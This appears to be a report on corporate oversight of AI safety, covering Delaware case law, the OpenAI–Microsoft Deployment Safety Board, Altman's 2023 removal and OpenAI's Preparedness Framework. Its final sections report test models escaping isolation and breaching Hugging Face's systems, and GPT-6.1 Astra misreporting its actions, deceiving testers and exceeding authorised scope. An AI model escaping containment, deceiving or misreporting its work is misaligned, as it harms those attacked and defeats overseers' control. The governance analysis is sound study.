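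Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found the stockholders' allegations remarkably similar to those against Blue Bell. Boeing's board had five standing committees, but none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general and concentrated on finance and production. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board was below the most senior officers and had no way of reporting to the directors. In the summer of 2018 an engineer at the 737 plant told a manager that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft, but his warning never reached the directors.

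The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the board a week after the first crash and assured it that the fleet was safe. The directors' first call about the crash was optional, and there are no minutes of it. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they decided to postpone any investigation of their own, and less than a month later a second aircraft crashed. The board created its first committee on aircraft safety that April.

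Boeing's lawyers pointed out that the board had followed the 737 MAX through certification by the Federal Aviation Administration. Zurn replied that the directors had done so to track production and revenue, and had left managers to decide what to tell them about safety. She allowed the information-systems claim to proceed.

She also allowed the claim that the board had ignored red flags. The board had never built an internal system to warn it of danger, but the directors knew of newspaper reports about the software's suspected role in the first crash and accepted Muilenburg's denials.

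Zurn used the directors' own words as evidence that they knew they were falling short. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed by email that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. He added that at Medtronic, where he had also been a director, every board meeting had opened with product safety. David Calhoun, then Boeing's lead director, later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Zurn treated Calhoun's statements as knowingly false, and as evidence that he knew what the board should have done. Collins's email is weaker evidence than she suggests, because he wrote it after both crashes and may only then have seen what was missing. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour.

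Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Both this case and Blue Bell's settled, so neither produced a trial verdict on whether the directors had acted in bad faith. The rulings establish what stockholders must allege to get past dismissal, and the size of the settlements suggests how much getting past dismissal is worth.

### McDonald's and the duty of officers

Boeing's stockholders also sued its officers, but Zurn dismissed that claim because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to pursue it. She did not have to rule on whether officers owe a duty of oversight. In January 2023 Laster held that they do.

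The defendant, David Fairhurst, ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Stockholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including coordinated complaints to the federal employment agency and a walkout in thirty cities, and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that Delaware law allowed oversight claims only against directors. Laster disagreed because officers run most companies day to day and a board cannot receive timely information unless officers first collect it. He cited, among other writings, an article by the lawyers Dominick Gattuso and Vernon Proctor, who thought oversight better suited to officers than to directors, though they warned in its title against expanding either group's personal liability.

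The duty generally covers an officer's own area, which for the chief executive is presumably the whole company. The officer must try in good faith to set up information systems there, recognise red flags, report them upwards and deal with them. Officers, like directors, are liable only for bad faith. At an AI developer, an officer in charge of model testing would breach the duty by knowingly hiding a result that the board would want to see. A finance chief would not normally have to look for such results, but could not dismiss credible evidence of lawbreaking as someone else's concern.

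Stockholders may still find the duty hard to enforce. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that Laster dismissed the whole McDonald's suit on March 1, 2023. According to JD Supra, the directors won because the stockholders had not adequately alleged that the directors responded to the red flags in bad faith. The claim against Fairhurst then failed because the stockholders had never asked the board to sue him and could not show that asking would have been futile. A board with a better record of its own therefore keeps more control over whether an officer has to answer in court.

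### Is model safety "mission critical"?

Courts expect more rigorous oversight of risks they consider "mission critical". Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the *Marchand* version of the oversight test, which is whether the board made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Food safety was such an issue at Blue Bell, as was aircraft safety at Boeing. Both companies depended on customers trusting their products, unsafe products could kill those customers, and regulators had set safety rules.

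A developer that earns nearly all its revenue from one family of models looks much like Blue Bell, since a serious accident could drive away its customers and force it to withdraw its only product. A large technology company with many other businesses could argue that its models are less central, though Boeing also had other businesses. Commercial aircraft was one of its four segments and brought in about 62 per cent of its revenue in 2017. By publishing safety frameworks, developers have also made one part of a plaintiff's case easier, because their directors could hardly claim not to know that safety was important.

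It is harder to say whether model safety is a compliance issue. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed federal safety rules, but a developer that breaks its own voluntary framework has not necessarily broken a law. In a 2009 case over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, the Court of Chancery declined to hold directors liable for failing to foresee how much business risk the bank was taking. A developer's directors could defend a risky launch as the same kind of business risk. That defence will weaken as legislatures turn safety practices into legal requirements. Even now it would not help a board much if it had not tried to learn about safety, because Allen's original description of the duty covered business performance as well as legal compliance.

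A more basic limit on what this law can do for AI safety is that a derivative suit recovers the company's own losses. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the claim before her concerned the billions that Boeing and its investors had lost. If a model helps a criminal attack a water system and the developer loses neither customers nor money, then however badly the board behaved, its stockholders have little to recover.

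The duty also concerns information more than authority. If a board learns that a model has crossed a danger threshold, questions the safety staff, concludes that the safeguards are good enough and votes to launch, it has met the duty, even if the decision proves disastrous. The law would treat the directors differently if they knew the launch was illegal, but it does not otherwise require them to stop a release or to give anyone else the power to stop one.

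### Whether a safety committee protects directors

The board can set up a committee by resolution, which removes the most damaging allegation in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, that the board had no way of hearing about safety. The committee needs a written mandate, regular meetings and reports that managers must deliver even when the news is bad. A staff group that answers only to the chief executive would leave the directors in much the same position as Boeing's directors, who did not know things that the company's Safety Review Board knew.

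But a committee also creates a record. If staff warn it that a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin, the minutes will show when the directors found out. If the directors then do nothing, a red-flags claim becomes easier to bring, so a board might be tempted to avoid asking about such risks.

That would be a poor defence. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect certain company records before they sue. Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, and Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that any evidence helpful to the board but missing from them did not exist. A board with no minutes on safety would therefore struggle to show that it had discussed the subject. Weil Gotshal (2021) stresses documenting safety oversight in a form the company can produce to stockholders. The 2025 act that rewrote Section 144 also narrowed inspection rights,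 mainly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Stockholders may now find it harder to get an email like Collins's before suing, so the minutes matter more to both sides.

A committee probably reduces directors' risk of liability if it acts on the warnings it receives. For example, its members might receive an alarming test result, order a second test, delay the launch by two weeks and record why they then approved it. A plaintiff could argue that their judgment was wrong but would have difficulty arguing that they acted in bad faith. Directors who collect warnings and never follow them up face a greater risk.

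None of this requires the committee to have binding power. A committee that can only read reports and advise the full board may protect the directors from liability almost as well as one that can halt a release, so fear of lawsuits alone gives a board little reason to grant the committee a veto.

### Who can sue

The Blue Bell case nearly failed over whether the stockholder could bring it. To sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and his operations head, the stockholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes. The Court of Chancery counted only seven. The Supreme Court added W.J. Rankin, who had spent 28 years at the company and risen from administrative assistant to finance chief under the Kruse family. The family had also led a fundraising campaign that got a college building named after him. Rankin had once voted against keeping Kruse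 as both chairman and chief executive, but the court thought that deciding whether to sue him was different and more serious. Directors at an AI developer who owe their careers to its founder might face similar doubts.

A shareholder can bring an ordinary derivative suit with any number of shares, but must normally have owned shares when the wrong occurred. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders suing to enforce the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance profit with public purpose must together own at least 2 per cent of its shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need only $2 million worth of shares if that is less than 2 per cent.

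The ownership threshold matters a great deal for the leading developers because of their size. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2 per cent of the shares would be worth about $10 billion, so only founders, major investors or a charity with a big stake could bring a balancing claim alone. Once the company listed its shares, an investor with $2 million of stock could do so. The threshold applies to suits over the balancing duty, so it probably does not block an ordinary oversight claim about the company's own losses.

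People who own no shares cannot bring either claim. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue the developer, but that suit would not enforce the directors' duty to oversee safety.

A charity has no stockholders, so the state attorney general is usually responsible for enforcing its directors' duties on the public's behalf. If a charity controls an AI developer, the attorney general can ask whether the charity's directors have neglected its purpose, even if the developer is profitable and its investors are content.

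## The OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, and OpenAI's board in 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, owned a minority stake in the nonprofit's commercial subsidiary and had no vote on the board. The two companies also ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Claims that managers had bypassed the safety board or misreported its approvals added to the directors' distrust of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The directors dismissed him that November, and he returned within five days.

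Much of the evidence comes from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competing developer, accused Altman and others of abandoning the charity's purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, witnesses testified under oath about the safety board and the dismissal. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the safety reviews.

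### A joint review before release

In a policy update for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had established the safety board's processes in 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold went to the board before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as a search engine. Staff prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Where appropriate, these covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Several models had gone through this process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

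Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as it would work inside a product, where engineers could add filters and other safeguards. A new OpenAI model therefore had to pass two reviews before reaching users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and OpenAI took part only in the first.

Microsoft's description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the safety board's power. The board was a joint body, so it presumably had members from both companies, but Microsoft named none of them. Microsoft also did not give the thresholds, a quorum or a voting rule, or say what would happen if OpenAI's members refused a model that Microsoft's members wanted. It called the process a review and did not say that a release needed the board's approval.

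These gaps matter more for a joint board than for a committee inside one company, because neither company can give orders to the other's staff. A refusal by the board might have bound Microsoft by contract, or only through instructions from Microsoft's own executives. The public description fits either arrangement.

The quality of the reviews is also uncertain. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified in a recorded deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

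### The test in India

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon found that it could produce insults, lies and sulky replies. Later that month, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had publicly tested a chatbot called "Sidney" in November 2022, with similar problems. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with drawing attention to the evidence. The traces users left online are good evidence that a test took place, but they don't show which model Microsoft used or whether anyone had approved it.

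In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but soon confirmed that they had included an early version of GPT-4, which the safety board had not reviewed beforehand. Neither Kokotajlo nor Microsoft was under oath, but Microsoft ran the tests and was admitting something it had an interest in denying.

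According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Their article drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. If their report is right, the safety board could not stop one of its two parent companies even when the other objected.

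Altman is accused of knowing about the test and not telling OpenAI's directors. According to Windows Central, he was at the relevant meeting and kept the information to himself, though OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. This claim rests on what people told reporters. Even if it is true, Microsoft would be responsible for skipping the review, and Altman for not telling his directors about it.

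Microsoft would have had a weak argument that a limited experiment was not a "release" and so fell outside the threshold rules, because the experiment involved members of the public, who reportedly did not know they were using GPT-4. The definition of a release matters because a company that can call deployment to its first few thousand users a test can put off the review until it has already committed itself to the product.

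### The GPT-4 features

Keach Hagey wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that, in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. By her account, Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

In a podcast in May 2024, Toner had made the more general accusation that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Her statements are recollections, and the strongest evidence for the GPT-4 claim would be the approval records, which OpenAI has not published. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman about former directors' accusations of dishonesty. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman mostly asked Molo to point him to specific testimony or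 said he was not aware of the accusations.

The safety board had apparently met and made at least one decision. The alleged failure came afterwards, when the directors heard that the safety board had approved more than it actually had. A false report of approval can do more damage than no report, because a director who believes that specialists have already cleared a feature has little reason to ask about it.

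### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on November 6, 2023, eleven days before Altman's dismissal. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, gave the main evidence about its review in a video deposition that the court played in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

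Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had described the same incident in a 2023 memo to other directors. In one heading, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had worked as its lawyer. The memo, which became a trial exhibit, documents what Sutskever believed at the time. But in his October 2025 deposition, he conceded that the information had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed a review. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

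The memo and Murati's testimony are therefore one witness's account. Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her, but Kwon's own evidence or a written legal opinion would better establish what the lawyers had advised. The safety board's records would show whether it reviewed the model.

Molo went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released the model without any safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on charities for Musk's side. Piedmont Exedra reported Schizer's reply that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Molo would prove the facts, so it is evidence about how boards should behave but not about whether the review took place. Altman's replies to Molo about dishonesty, as Gold and Delouya reported them, were too general to settle whether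 it did.

Those involved could also have honestly disagreed about the rules. If GPT-4 Turbo was mainly a faster and cheaper version of a model that the safety board had already reviewed, a lawyer might reasonably have concluded that it did not reach a new threshold. Since the thresholds are secret, outsiders can't tell whether that reading was plausible.

### Who controlled what the safety board saw

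The India test is the clearest example of a failure to convene the safety board, because Microsoft has acknowledged that the board did not review the model first. The argument over GPT-4 Turbo was also about whether anyone had to bring the model to the board. In both cases, people who wanted to launch could influence whether the board had anything to decide, and any power the board had to refuse a model depended on someone bringing it the model.

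The safety board would have needed a list of every model and test that either company planned to put in front of users, and the right to decide for itself which of them met the thresholds; a stronger voting rule would not have helped. The engineers who switch a model on could also have required a recorded approval number first. Microsoft could still have ignored these rules, but its staff would have had to break one openly.

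OpenAI's own directors had a similar difficulty. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Robertson and colleagues report that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. Zilis has children with Musk, whose lawyers called her as a witness, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point. In Altman's defence, ChatGPT was a new way to use a type of model that OpenAI already offered, and few people expected it to become so popular. A manager could have thought the release too minor to report to the directors, which is a good reason not to let managers alone decide what to report.

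### The vote to remove Altman

The directors could decide Altman's future without waiting for him to raise it. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, and the board could also dismiss the chief executive. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on these decisions.

Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd had left the board during 2023, reducing it from nine directors to six. The remaining directors were Altman, Sutskever, Toner, the company's president Greg Brockman, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority now required four votes instead of five. Sutskever testified that for at least a year he had thought about proposing Altman's removal, and that he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously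 friendly with Altman.

At the request of the independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, Sutskever put together a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three, in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about him] disappear". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

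On Friday, November 17, 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to remove Altman. He learned of his removal only minutes beforehand. The board announced that he had not been consistently candid with it and made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company that day.

### Five days in November

Microsoft received little notice of the decision. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then helped mediate talks about Altman's return, which several investors also pressed for. Murati kept in touch with Altman throughout. When he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Fortune (2026) reported the exchange from the trial exhibits.

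The directors resisted at first. They briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, but Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's executives warned the board at a meeting that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner had replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

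On Sunday, November 19, the board rejected Altman's return and chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI research team. By the next day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

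OpenAI announced an agreement late on November 21, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined the board along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted that investigation, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

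This finding can be reconciled with the disputes over the safety board, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misreports safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But OpenAI did not release a full report, so outsiders can't see how the firm weighed the incidents involving GPT-4. Zilis testified that this lack of openness worried her more than anything else about the episode, according to Robertson and colleagues.

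### Why the decision did not hold

The directors had *authority*, and WilmerHale's conclusion about their discretion supports that. They had no problem with *convening*, since they discussed the dismissal in private and voted without Altman's consent. On paper they also had *binding dissent*, since no higher body overruled them. Altman came back because the directors agreed to it, and that decision was as lawful as the decision to remove him.

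The board could dismiss a chief executive by four votes, but it could not make its first decision last without hundreds of engineers who were willing to work for his successor. Microsoft had no vote, but it did not need to control the board to weaken that decision, because its offer of jobs made it much easier for those engineers to leave. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Her interpretation overstates Microsoft's legal position. At the trial, Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that the company had not been present at the events they described.

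Another explanation is that the directors made mistakes. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. In his memo, he suggested people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. Murati, who had supplied much of his evidence, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She wanted Altman back because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

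A clear public explanation might have persuaded some employees. The board's short statement gave them little information to weigh against Altman's account, and McCauley testified that she had heard Altman and Brockman were calling staff about an "evil coup". But better preparation by the directors would not have removed the financial pressure. Employees were expecting a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put it at risk. Microsoft would still have had the same reasons to recruit Altman.

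A board's refusal to release a model would not necessarily collapse in the same way. Dismissing a popular leader is a much greater shock than delaying a product by two months, which leaves staff with the same jobs and the same chief executive. Employees would have less reason to resign, and some would probably agree with the directors. Pressure on the board would grow if the refusal lasted long enough to threaten the company's revenue or share value. To make the refusal last, the board would need to record its reasons as it went along and explain them to senior staff before announcing the decision.

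The reversal may also have weakened the board's power. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and then reversed the decision within a week, so a later chief executive has less reason to fear it. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she was concerned because the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as their predecessors. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a board committee for safety and security, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases.

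## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: a staff body that recommends

At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews powerful models before the chief executive decides whether to release them. OpenAI created the group and a dedicated Preparedness team in the first version of its safety framework (OpenAI, 2023), a month after Altman's return. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains the current rules on who decides.

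The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up AI development. A model reaches the *High* threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates a danger with no ready precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

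In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the April 2025 text is still the one to read. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document tied to legal requirements and does not replace the Preparedness Framework.

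### What Appendix B allows

Appendix B sets out the rules on decisions in one page. It gives the final say to the chief executive or a delegate, calls whoever decides "OpenAI Leadership", and does not restrict who the delegate can be. The chief executive could pick the head of a product team or the Safety Advisory Group's own chair. Picking the chair would turn the group's advice into something close to a decision.

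Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them for continuity. The appendix sets no minimum size, quorum or voting rule, and does not specify whether leadership can remove members before their term ends.

The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. In a group of seven, if six members think the safeguards are too weak and the chair disagrees, the group can still recommend release. Giving the chair the final decision avoids the voting paradox described earlier for the three-member committee, but the chief executive may receive one opinion and never hear of the six objections. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but doesn't promise to record dissents. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and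 the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so they have some chance of noticing a problem.

Appendix B also states that the group cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, which prevents the group from holding up the company's decisions by failing to meet. But the clause is broad enough to let leadership act before receiving a recommendation, as well as against one. The group therefore has no authority over the release decision and no binding dissent, and leadership does not have to wait to consult it.

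The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. A chief executive could therefore change the group's powers even if the group objected.

### The group's ruling on scope

Although the group otherwise makes recommendations, it "is responsible for making the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents it uses only in-house if they represent a substantial increase in capability. It can also include a significant change to an older model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, or a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

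Suppose OpenAI builds a cheaper version of a released model and gives it control of a web browser. If the framework doesn't cover the new model, nobody has to report on its capabilities, and the group makes no recommendation to the chief executive. If the framework does cover it, the chief executive can still release it over the group's objection, but normally only after staff have tested it and left a record that the directors can read. A body that decides which models the framework covers can therefore at least make the company examine a model before releasing it. A veto is no use if the model never comes up for review, as in the argument over GPT-4 Turbo.

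The group's power to decide scope applies only in ambiguous cases, and the framework does not require anyone to bring such cases to the group. A product manager who thinks the answer is obvious need not consult it, although any employee can report a suspected breach under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. Appendix B also gives leadership "all final decisions", which a chief executive could read as including decisions about scope. Lawyers usually treat a specific rule as an exception to a general one, which favours the group, but the framework does not specify who would settle the conflict.

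The group also reviews and approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm and determine the thresholds. This power is less visible, but it may be easier to use because no launch date is at stake.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a rule

After deciding that a model is covered, OpenAI must still decide which safeguards it needs. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the protections against misalignment that the framework requires at that level. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer or user did not intend.) The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

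OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these protections only when high cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The framework's text partly supports both sides. The column describing the risk from a High cyber model discusses the danger of the model evading OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The column listing safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without that condition. The critics' reading of the requirement is plainer. OpenAI's reading explains why the requirement exists, but a company that can explain its own rule after a release has a lot of freedom in applying it. Appendix B does not give the group, or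 anyone else, final authority to interpret the framework.

### From test results to a launch

For a covered model, staff first run automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the results into a *Capabilities Report* and send it to the group.

The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Under the framework, it must consider all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than rely on a score alone. If the group is unsure, it can recommend a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

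If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a *Safeguards Report*. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with protections, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group faces some initial pressure to find a way to launch.

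Leadership makes the decision. The board's safety committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

| Step | Who acts | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Staff, or the group if coverage is unclear | Leadership; the group can only require a review |
| Capabilities Report | Testing staff | Leadership; a late report delays the launch only if leadership waits for it |
| Threshold finding | The group | Leadership; the group's finding triggers the safeguard rules but does not enforce them |
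| Safeguards Report | Staff | Leadership |
| Recommendation | The group, with the chair settling its view | Leadership; a negative recommendation has no force of its own |
| Release decision | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or the delegate |
| Board review | The board and its safety committee | The board, if it learns of the problem in time |

The framework does not make board review a condition of launch, so a reversal could come when the model is already in use.

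### Astra and the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then applied its Critical rules for the first time, to a different unreleased model, Astra.

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists only the company as its author and does not identify who reached the conclusion.

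OpenAI made the firm designation on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The threshold finding required judgement. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a test in which Astra had to break into a widely used web browser. Experts supervised but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then took 12 more hours to adapt it to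 the official release. It also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that finding to avoid the Critical label, but it chose the stricter category, which counts in its favour.

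Under the framework, the group was responsible for making this finding, but the system card says only "we determined". The card is more specific about the launch, stating that the internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. So the group advised on Astra's release and leadership made the decision, as Appendix B provides.

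Outsiders can't tell whether the group attached conditions that leadership dropped, whether its members agreed, or whether the chair overruled them. OpenAI also didn't say whether "leadership" meant Altman or a delegate, or whether the directors examined the decision before September 3.

It is less clear which standard the group applied. For a Critical cyber model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but the published text describes such requirements in detail only for High. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra before finishing the update.

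OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back a large training run until August 28. OpenAI could argue that its duty to halt began only once it was sure Astra was Critical, and that by then it had defined and built the stronger safeguards. That defence is reasonable if an internal Critical standard existed. But OpenAI published no such standard, so nobody outside the company can check whether Astra's safeguards met it. The leaders who wanted to launch the model also had the power to decide that the standard was good enough.

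### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. She described a trade-off: the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI also wanted it to respect limits.

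Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

The reports differ on how final the decision was. Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved the release, while Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, wrote that researchers' concerns had delayed it. If Beaumont is right about the researchers, staff warnings reached someone with the power to act on them. But it is unclear whether those researchers included the Safety Advisory Group, and Jain does not say in the published remarks who made the decision.

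It is unclear whether the decision went through the Preparedness Framework. Deception and exceeding instructions are not among the three abilities it tracks, but they bear on whether safeguards are adequate, because the framework lets OpenAI rely on a model's good behaviour as one of its protections against misalignment. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, the group could have found that this protection had failed. Jain's words fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if managers held the model back because customers would not want an assistant that misreports its own work.

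The decision shows that somebody at OpenAI is able and willing to stop a planned release, which partly meets the demand by Rosenbacke and colleagues for a stop that a company has actually used. It shows less about the group, because Appendix B leaves that decision to leadership and there is no sign that leadership wanted to launch. An advisory body would be tested if it recommended against a release that the chief executive wanted.

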